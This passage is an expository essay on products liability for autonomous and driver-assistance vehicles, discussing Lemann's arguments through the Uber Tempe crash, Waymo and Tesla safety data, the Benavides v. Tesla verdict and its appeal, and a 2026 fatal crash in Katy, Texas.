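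The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from how objects of that type usually behave. It treated a pedestrian in a crosswalk as trying to cross the street. Uber's programmers had not accounted for jaywalking, so the software predicted the path of a pedestrian anywhere else in the road from past positions alone.

Uber's software kept reclassifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unidentified object, and each time it stopped using the record of where she had been. It registered the need to brake or steer only about a second before impact. Uber's safety operator, who should have intervened, was watching a television show on her phone.

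Uber has since corrected both programming errors. The investigators also found that the Volvo's factory-fitted driver assistance would have prevented the crash, but Uber had switched it off so it would not interfere with testing.

A jury could follow all of this. Casey (2020) reaches a similar conclusion in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* from earlier deaths caused by faulty software, in which people established fault without finding the faulty line of code.

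Marchant and Bazzi, writing about the same crash, think a human driver would probably not have seen Herzberg in time either. If so, making Uber pay might hold autonomous vehicles to a higher standard than people and keep safer cars off the road. Lemann would answer that a human driver is the wrong comparison, because this car detected her in time to stop and two identifiable design mistakes kept it from doing so. The comparison also favors Uber less than it seems to, because a person driving the same Volvo with its factory systems switched on would probably not have killed her.

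Still, the crash supports only part of Lemann's case. It shows that ordinary people can understand some software failures, but it does not test whether a good safety record should excuse one, because Uber was running a test program and had no such record. No court ruled on the question either, since Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks.

Finding out what happened is also expensive. Federal investigators spent twenty months on the Tempe crash, and few injured people could pay for a similar investigation. Calo gives the example of Toyotas that seemed to accelerate by themselves. The Department of Transportation lacked the expertise to check the software and had to ask NASA, which cleared it after four months. Lemann also leaves open the possibility that future driving software will learn its behavior in ways that give investigators no missing rule to find.

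### Whether liability delays safer cars

The best argument against Lemann is that lawsuits could lead to more deaths than their benefits justify. Marchant and Bazzi point out that an autonomous vehicle can sense and react to much more than a person can, so after almost any crash a lawyer can argue that the vehicle should have avoided it. They also expect juries to be harsh toward unfamiliar artificial intelligence and to award larger punitive damages. Manufacturers could pay more even as crashes become less frequent.

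Marchant and Bazzi give the example of Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who collided with a self-driving General Motors car in San Francisco in December 2017. The police report blamed Nilsson alone. He sued anyway, and the company settled on terms that his lawyer said satisfied him. Marchant and Bazzi doubt that a lawyer would have taken the case if a person had been driving the car.

Suppose each death in the invented city costs whoever is liable $10 million. When people drove, defects caused two of the 100 deaths, so manufacturers paid $20 million and drivers or their insurers were responsible for the rest. If manufacturers now have to pay for all 10 remaining deaths, they owe $100 million. Their liability has increased fivefold because they sold a product that saves 90 lives a year. If that prospect delays the switch to autonomous vehicles by a year, 90 more people die.

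This is a serious objection to absolute liability and to juries that see a defect in every crash, but a weaker one to Lemann's rule if courts apply it accurately. Manufacturers would then pay for one death, or $10 million, half of what they paid before. Car owners would also save on insurance because they would no longer be liable for 98 deaths a year, so manufacturers could charge them more for the vehicles. If the public wants the technology sooner, the government can subsidize it, whereas immunity would put the cost on the few people injured by defective vehicles.

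Past predictions about tort liability for vehicle automation have been too gloomy. In 1993 the conventional view was that nobody could insure systems like adaptive cruise control unless legislatures limited tort liability, yet manufacturers sold them for the next 25 years. Bryant Walker Smith (2017), in *Automated Driving and Product Liability*, expected the automated driving industry to bear "a bigger slice of a smaller pie" of crash costs, and he expected that slice to be large but not extraordinarily so. Johnson (2021), in *Overhyping Mass Torts for Autonomous Vehicles*, also thinks that fears of mass litigation do not justify federal legislation blocking tort claims. He adds that the remaining risks may fall unfairly on some people even if roads become safer overall.

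### Paying victims without proof of a defect

Some scholars favor compensating victims whether or not the vehicle was defective. Donald Gifford predicted in a 2018 article that liability for autonomous vehicles would come to resemble workers' compensation. In his model, the choice among strict liability, negligence and no-fault compensation depends partly on the social utility of a new technology, a factor close to the one Lemann wants courts to ignore.

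Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed the most detailed scheme, which they called manufacturer enterprise responsibility, in 2019. As Calo summarizes it in his response to them, Congress would replace state tort claims for bodily injury with a compulsory fund once autonomous vehicles made up perhaps a quarter of all registered vehicles. Manufacturers would be responsible for those injuries. Abraham and Rabin doubt that courts, juries or federal agencies have the expertise to judge "esoteric, algorithm-based design differences" between vehicles.

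In the invented city, a fund of this kind could pay all 10 families, including the nine who might get nothing under Lemann's rule, and none would need a software expert. Each manufacturer would still have a reason to make its vehicles safer if its contributions depended on the injuries they caused. The fund would have an advantage over a defect claim, which may be too expensive to bring.

The tenth family would lose something, though, because they would receive the same kind of payment as everyone else and nobody would have to establish that the manufacturer's software had ignored a working sensor. That loss matters if tort law exists partly to hold wrongdoers to account, as Lemann thinks it does. But a family that badly needs the money may care more about getting paid quickly.

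Calo calls the scheme sensible for the way Americans use cars now but warns against writing it into national law. Abraham and Rabin largely assumed that individuals would own their vehicles and insure them against property damage, whereas Calo expected companies to run large fleets, as robotaxi firms have since begun to do. He also asks why driverless cars should have an elaborate fund when surgical robots and drones raise the same problem of expertise. Autonomous vehicles are still a tiny fraction of American traffic, and even supporters of the fund need a way to handle crashes that happen before it begins.

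*Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Changing Lanes, proposes a simpler rule that could apply immediately. States would refuse a permit to any company that does not accept full liability for incidents that occur while its system is driving. The injured person would deal with one company, which could later recover the money from its suppliers. It is easier for outsiders to see whether a company is willing to accept liability for its driving software than to judge the software itself. Waymo already accepts this responsibility, according to the newsletter, but no state has yet adopted the rule.

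The main counterargument the essay considers comes from *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System* (2012), in which Marchant and Lindor feared that heavy liability would make small companies uninsurable and protect the large ones. The essay replies that insurers can price responsibility a company accepts in advance more easily than an occasional enormous verdict, like the $243 million against Tesla in 2025. This seems right, but willingness to pay also depends on wealth. Waymo belongs to Alphabet, and a small company with equally safe vehicles might hesitate to pay.

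The term "full liability" is also unclear. If it covers only what tort law already requires, the plaintiff still has to prove negligence or a defect. If it covers every injury, the company would have to pay a motorcyclist like Nilsson even if he caused the crash.

### Robotaxi safety data

In 2019 the case for autonomous vehicles depended mostly on predictions. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, Waymo's March 2026 safety update covers 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, Waymo's vehicles had 92 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, and 82 percent fewer involving any injury. Waymo produced these figures itself, but the newsletter describes them as broadly consistent with earlier studies.

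They are weaker evidence about deaths alone. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have been involved in only about two deaths over the distance the autonomous vehicles drove, too few for a reliable comparison.

The data make the worry that lawsuits could delay autonomous vehicles more serious, because the vehicles now have a record of preventing injuries. They are also consistent with Lemann's argument, which already assumed that autonomous vehicles would be much safer than human drivers. Waymo's experience in Austin illustrates his point. Austin's school district documented at least 25 occasions during the 2025–26 school year when Waymo vehicles passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo changed the software in December 2025, but the violations continued into 2026. If one of those vehicles had hit a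 child, a court could not have used the 92 percent figure to determine whether the software was defective.

Autonomous vehicles also vary in safety. According to federal records, Tesla's Austin robotaxis had 15 crashes in about 800,000 miles of paid rides through mid-March 2026, or roughly one every 53,000 miles. Tesla's benchmark for human drivers is one minor collision every 229,000 miles. The comparison is rough because there were few crashes and other drivers may have caused some of them. A rule that excused manufacturers because autonomous vehicles are safer would therefore have to specify which manufacturers' vehicles it covered, and perhaps which software versions.

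Tesla removes the descriptions of its crashes from the public version of these reports, so outsiders cannot check who was at fault. A person who sues over one of these crashes can ask a court to make the company hand over its records.

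## Warnings, inattentive drivers and the Tesla cases

Unlike a robotaxi, a car using Tesla's Level 2 systems always has a driver who can be blamed for a crash. Since 2022, Lemann's writing on automated driving has mostly concerned what should happen when that driver stops watching the road.

### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is the tendency of people who supervise an automated system to trust it too much and stop paying attention. In *A Glimpse into Tesla's New "Full Self Driving" Technology* (2022), a post on Marquette University Law School's faculty blog, Lemann cited research showing that people are notoriously bad at tasks that require "passive vigilance."

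A more reliable system can make the problem worse. Suppose one car makes a dangerous steering mistake every ten minutes and another makes one every 5,000 miles. The first car's driver soon learns to keep both hands ready. The second car's driver may go months without seeing a mistake, and every uneventful trip makes it seem safer to look at a phone. At 65 mph, a driver who looks down for three seconds travels about 285 feet, nearly the length of a football field.

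Lemann's post discussed a day that *New York Times* reporters spent with an airline pilot who was testing Full Self Driving in Jacksonville, Florida. The car handled traffic lights and difficult left turns, but it also veered into a motel parking lot and almost hit a parked car, and later it abandoned a turn and headed into oncoming traffic. The pilot was ready to take over, but Lemann worried about other drivers, since most people are much worse than a pilot at paying attention with nothing to do. Tesla still checked drivers' attention by detecting hands on the steering wheel, a method Lemann called plainly inadequate.

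### When a warning is enough

Tesla tells drivers to watch the road at all times, so it can respond to an injured driver's claim by pointing to that warning. Lemann's main academic article on this area of law is *The Duty to Warn in the Age of Automation*, which the *Kentucky Law Journal* published in 2022. His CV lists four presentations of the paper between September 2020 and October 2021, before any lawsuit over Autopilot had reached a jury. His blog posts discuss the same subject in relation to particular crashes.

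The law on warnings has changed. Under a comment in the *Restatement (Second)*, a seller who gives a warning may assume that people will read and follow it, and a product that is safe when they do is not defective. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, by contrast, if a manufacturer can reasonably design a danger out of a product, a warning that leaves much of the danger in place is no substitute. Bryant Walker Smith made this point about Tesla in a remark reproduced by Stanford CIS, a law school research center: "in products liability warnings don't protect you against design defect claims."

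The design claim matters more because people who ignore the manual often have weak warning claims. *Driving Uncertainty*, an article in the technology law journal MTLR, describes two examples. In *Bloxom v. Bloxom* (1987), the court held that a better warning would have been futile because the user had never read the manual. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Rushford* (2007), the court held that Ford had no duty to add to the warnings in its manual. The article still treats whether a warning in a manual is sufficient as an open question.

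A design claim often depends on foreseeable misuse, which is improper use that a manufacturer could have expected and may have to design against. Tesla's instructions for Autopilot told drivers to keep the system off ordinary streets and to keep watching the road. A driver can follow the first instruction by making a single decision, but can understand the second and still fail to follow it an hour into a trip. A warning therefore seems a much weaker answer to inattention than to use on the wrong road. Even for use on the wrong road, software that prevents Autopilot from switching on there would work better than a warning in the manual.

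Advertising can also undo a warning. Robertson argues that products liability law already offers a way to share responsibility between drivers and carmakers, partly because carmakers have worked to win the public's trust in automation.

If the research on vigilance is right, a Level 2 system helps cause the inattention its manual warns against. Manufacturers can reply that drivers of ordinary cars also text, speed and fall asleep. In *Maywald*, the Arizona Supreme Court refused to hold Toyota liable for failing to protect others from a sleeping driver, but nothing about the 4Runner in that case encouraged its driver to sleep.

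### Tesla's two wins in 2023

Tesla won the first Autopilot case to reach a jury. Justine Hsu was using Autopilot in stop-and-go traffic in Arcadia, California, when her car swerved into a concrete median at 20 to 30 mph. The airbag shattered her jaw and knocked out several teeth. She sued Tesla and the airbag's manufacturer, and on April 21, 2023, the jury found neither liable.

Lemann discussed the case four days later in *Tesla Wins First Trial Involving "Autopilot," but More Serious Cases Loom* (2023). He wrote that the system had clearly malfunctioned, but that Hsu was using it on a city street and, according to the owner's manual, its steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads. The jury decided that Autopilot had performed as a reasonable consumer would expect. Several jurors told Reuters that the instructions made it clear that the driver had a duty to pay attention.

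He thought this would hurt other plaintiffs' cases, because in every fatal Autopilot crash the driver had obviously failed to watch the road. Walter Huang's family had a stronger case in one respect, since he died on a divided highway of the kind Autopilot was designed for. But Huang was playing a game on his phone when his car steered into a barrier, and he had told friends and family that the car tended to veer at that spot. Tesla settled the case just before trial.

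Tesla won again in October 2023, when a California jury decided the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. The driver in the crash had been drinking.

Lemann had suggested in April that bystanders might have more success in court than drivers. A jury can fault a driver for not reading the manual, but a pedestrian never agreed to supervise the car. One of the bystander suits he mentioned was over a death in the Florida Keys.

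### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S about 100 miles home from his office in Boca Raton. He was on the phone with American Airlines, trying to book a flight, when he dropped the phone and bent down to find it. He was on a two-lane road in Key Largo with Autopilot engaged, and he was pressing the accelerator. The car was going more than 60 mph in a 45 mph zone when it ran a stop sign where the road ended at a T-intersection and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the far side.

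Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old college student, was standing beside the Tahoe with her date, Dillon Angulo. The crash killed her and severely injured him. The legal study site Quimbee reports that Autopilot detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians, but neither alerted McGee nor braked.

Angulo and the estate of Benavides sued Tesla. Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom for summary judgment, which ends a claim before trial if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. She largely refused in June 2025. Lemann explained her opinion in *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* (2025), which focuses on two theories of design defect.

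Under the first theory, Autopilot was defective because drivers could switch it on outside its operational design domain. Tesla's instructions restricted it to divided highways without stop signs or crossing traffic, but the software let McGee use it in Key Largo. Lemann noted that the same problem had come up in Autopilot deaths since Joshua Brown's in 2016.

The second theory was that Tesla did too little to make sure drivers were paying attention. The car checked whether somebody was holding the steering wheel by detecting small forces on it, and owners had learned to fool it by wedging an orange or a water bottle in the wheel. A driver who ignored the audible warnings got a "strikeout," which turned Autopilot off, but the driver could restore it by shifting the car into park and back into drive. McGee had collected 23 strikeouts in three months of owning the car, including one on the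 trip that ended in the crash.

Lawyers had anticipated this argument for years. After Brown's death, Insurance Journal's *Autopilot Warning May Not Help Tesla in Crash Defense* (2016) suggested that plaintiffs could argue the software did too little to keep drivers attentive. Walker Smith told the magazine that Tesla's conduct would not have to be the biggest cause of a crash, "but just a cause."

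Tesla could cite the strikeouts as evidence that McGee had repeatedly ignored its warnings, while the plaintiffs could respond that Tesla's own system had recorded his inattention 23 times and kept restoring his access to Autopilot. One of the plaintiffs' experts testified that a longer wait after a strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculative, and Bloom left it for the jury. The opinion doesn't establish that a longer wait would have worked, since McGee might have driven just as badly without Autopilot. But a longer wait is a cheap software change, which makes it a strong candidate for a reasonable alternative design.

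Bloom also let the jury consider punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct. This allowed evidence about Tesla's publicity, including a 2016 video, staged by Tesla, of a car driving with Autopilot engaged. Its caption said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons." Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, argues that McGee thought he could use his phone because Tesla's marketing had led him to believe Autopilot would prevent a crash. If so, he would be an example of the misplaced trust Robertson describes, though a driver facing blame has an obvious reason to describe his beliefs this way.

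At trial, Tesla blamed McGee and argued that no Level 2 system could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings testified that the car had correctly detected that it was about to leave "drivable space," but she did not know why it failed to react.

### Dividing the damages

On August 1, 2025, the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It was the first verdict against Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash. AI Standard of Care, a website on AI liability, puts the compensatory damages, the money meant to cover the victims' losses, at $129 million. Tesla's bill works out as follows:

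- 33 percent of $129 million in compensatory damages is about $42.6 million.
- The jury awarded another $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.
- The total is about $242.6 million, which explains why reports give both $242 million and $243 million.

The other 67 percent of the compensatory damages, about $86.4 million, was McGee's share, which Tesla does not have to pay. McGee was not a defendant at the trial because he had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum.

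In *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), Lemann called the result a major vindication of the plaintiffs' theory and a warning that blaming the driver may not work with juries. He also stressed that the case was unusual. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver, and a driver with McGee's share of the fault would usually collect nothing.

This follows from comparative fault, the rule that divides responsibility by percentage. Suppose a driver suffers $1 million in losses and a jury finds him 67 percent responsible and the manufacturer 33 percent. In most states he would get nothing, because they bar plaintiffs whose share of the fault is too high, generally at or just above half. A few states, including California, would subtract his share and award him $330,000. Even there, he must first prove that the product was defective, which the drivers'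 side failed to do in both 2023 trials.

The bar greatly weakens the pressure on manufacturers. Suppose ten crashes each cause $10 million in harm, which falls on the inattentive driver in eight crashes and on a bystander in the other two. If juries put 33 percent of the blame on the manufacturer every time, its share of the harm is $33 million. In a state with the bar, it would pay only its share of the bystanders' harm, or $6.6 million, even though the same design contributed to all ten crashes.

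A defender of the bar could say that drivers already have the best possible reason to stay alert, because their own lives are at stake. That argument is weaker if automation complacency makes them misjudge the danger. It also seems odd to require a manufacturer to design against inattention and then excuse it because the driver was inattentive. Still, a driver who gets 23 strikeouts has had plenty of notice, and a rule that excused him entirely because of automation complacency would go too far.

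### The appeal

Lemann cautioned in August 2025 that a court might overturn or reduce the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the case was still pending in August 2026.

Business groups have supported Tesla. On July 9, 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief for reversal, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed another with three other groups, including a trade association for property and casualty insurers. On its case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), the Chamber argues that the verdict expands products liability law by creating a duty to adopt nonstandard automotive features, and that the punitive damages are excessive.

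The first objection resembles the Arizona court's reasoning in *Maywald*, decided two days earlier. But the plaintiffs in *Benavides* challenged a system that Tesla had chosen to sell, and they proposed, among other changes, stopping it from working on roads where Tesla said not to use it. This is closer to fixing an existing feature than to demanding a new one.

The punitive damages look more vulnerable. They are about 1.6 times the victims' total compensatory damages, but 4.7 times if a court counts only the share Tesla must pay. MTLR reports that in another Autopilot case in 2025, a Florida state appeals court ruled that the record did not show the knowledge of danger that the plaintiff needed for punitive damages.

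Lemann is writing about the case at greater length in a forthcoming chapter, "Lessons from the First Autonomous Vehicle Trial," for the *Research Handbook on Products Liability Law*, edited by Timothy S. Kaye. He presented the chapter at a University of Connecticut insurance law workshop in April 2026. The title is not quite literal, since two Tesla trials came earlier. The appeal could still change the lessons of the case.

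Between the verdict and June 2026, Tesla settled several other cases over fatal crashes and retired the Autopilot name. It still says that its Level 2 system makes driving safer, a claim the two sides hotly disputed at trial. By the argument in Lemann's 2019 article, Tesla could be right about that and still be liable for a particular defect.

### The crash in Katy, Texas

In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 ran off a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The car reportedly had a driver-assistance system engaged. Ashok Elluswamy, a Tesla vice president, wrote on X that the car was going 73 mph and that the driver "manually overrode self-driving by pressing the accelerator all the ..."

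Lemann compared the crash with *Benavides* in *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot" Crash* (2026), which he posted on June 23. Both drivers had a foot on the accelerator and were driving far over the speed limit on a surface street, and both cars went straight off the road into a large, easily visible object. He thought the software might again have failed to react to the end of drivable space. One of the *Benavides* theories would be hard to apply to the newer crash, because Tesla allows its newer system to operate on residential streets.

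In July, the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings supported part of Tesla's account, confirming that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). Preliminary findings do not settle why a crash happened, and a full explanation may take some time.

Lemann returned to the case on the Marquette Law School blog on July 17 and argued that the word "overridden" was probably somewhat misleading. The evidence in *Benavides* had shown that pressing the accelerator overrode only the part of Autopilot that adjusted speed to traffic. Automatic steering, emergency braking and collision warnings stayed on, so a driver could press the pedal while still relying on the car to steer and to stop in an emergency. Lemann said he was not certain whether Full Self Driving responds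 the same way.

A reader, Nkozi Knight, had already objected to the comparison in a comment on the June post. Knight wrote that *Benavides* was about relying too much on limited automation, whereas flooring the accelerator is "active human control." On this view, it is fair to ask whether the car should have braked or cut its power, but a court should look first at the driver's responsibility.

Knight's objection is strong. McGee's speed was consistent with trusting Autopilot to steer and brake, but it is hard to see why anyone relying on a system would floor the accelerator on a residential street. Automation complacency explains why people stop acting, but this driver did something drastic. However, the pedal data do not show why he did it, and pressing the wrong pedal by mistake would raise different questions from deliberate speeding. The data also do not show whether the car detected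 the end of the road and could have slowed down. Avila's family is suing both the driver and Tesla, according to ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026), so a court may have to examine both.

The driver blamed Full Self Driving for the crash, according to the headline of Carscoops' *Tesla Driver Who Blamed FSD For Fatal Home Crash Charged With Manslaughter* (2026). He had been arrested for manslaughter by early July. No court had tested the accusation when Lemann wrote about it. To Lemann's knowledge, this was only the second prosecution of a driver for a crash involving misuse of an automated driving system. In the first, a driver using Autopilot ran a red light and killed two people.

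Lemann asked how far drivers should have to understand these systems and stay vigilant, and how far manufacturers should have to design for known human weaknesses. He called the involvement of criminal law "a welcome development." He thought McGee's $1,000 fine and settlement were "little more than a slap on the wrist." A prosecution can hold a driver responsible in a way that a settlement, which an insurer may pay, often does not. Prosecuting the driver also need not excuse the manufacturer, because a jury in a civil case can still find that a defective design contributed to the death.

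Prosecutions risk making it easier for manufacturers to present every crash as the driver's crime. Manslaughter in Texas also requires recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a serious risk. A driver whose attention drifts after an hour of smooth automated driving may be careless without being reckless. Repeated strikeouts would be much better evidence of recklessness, since they show that the driver carried on after being warned about his inattention.
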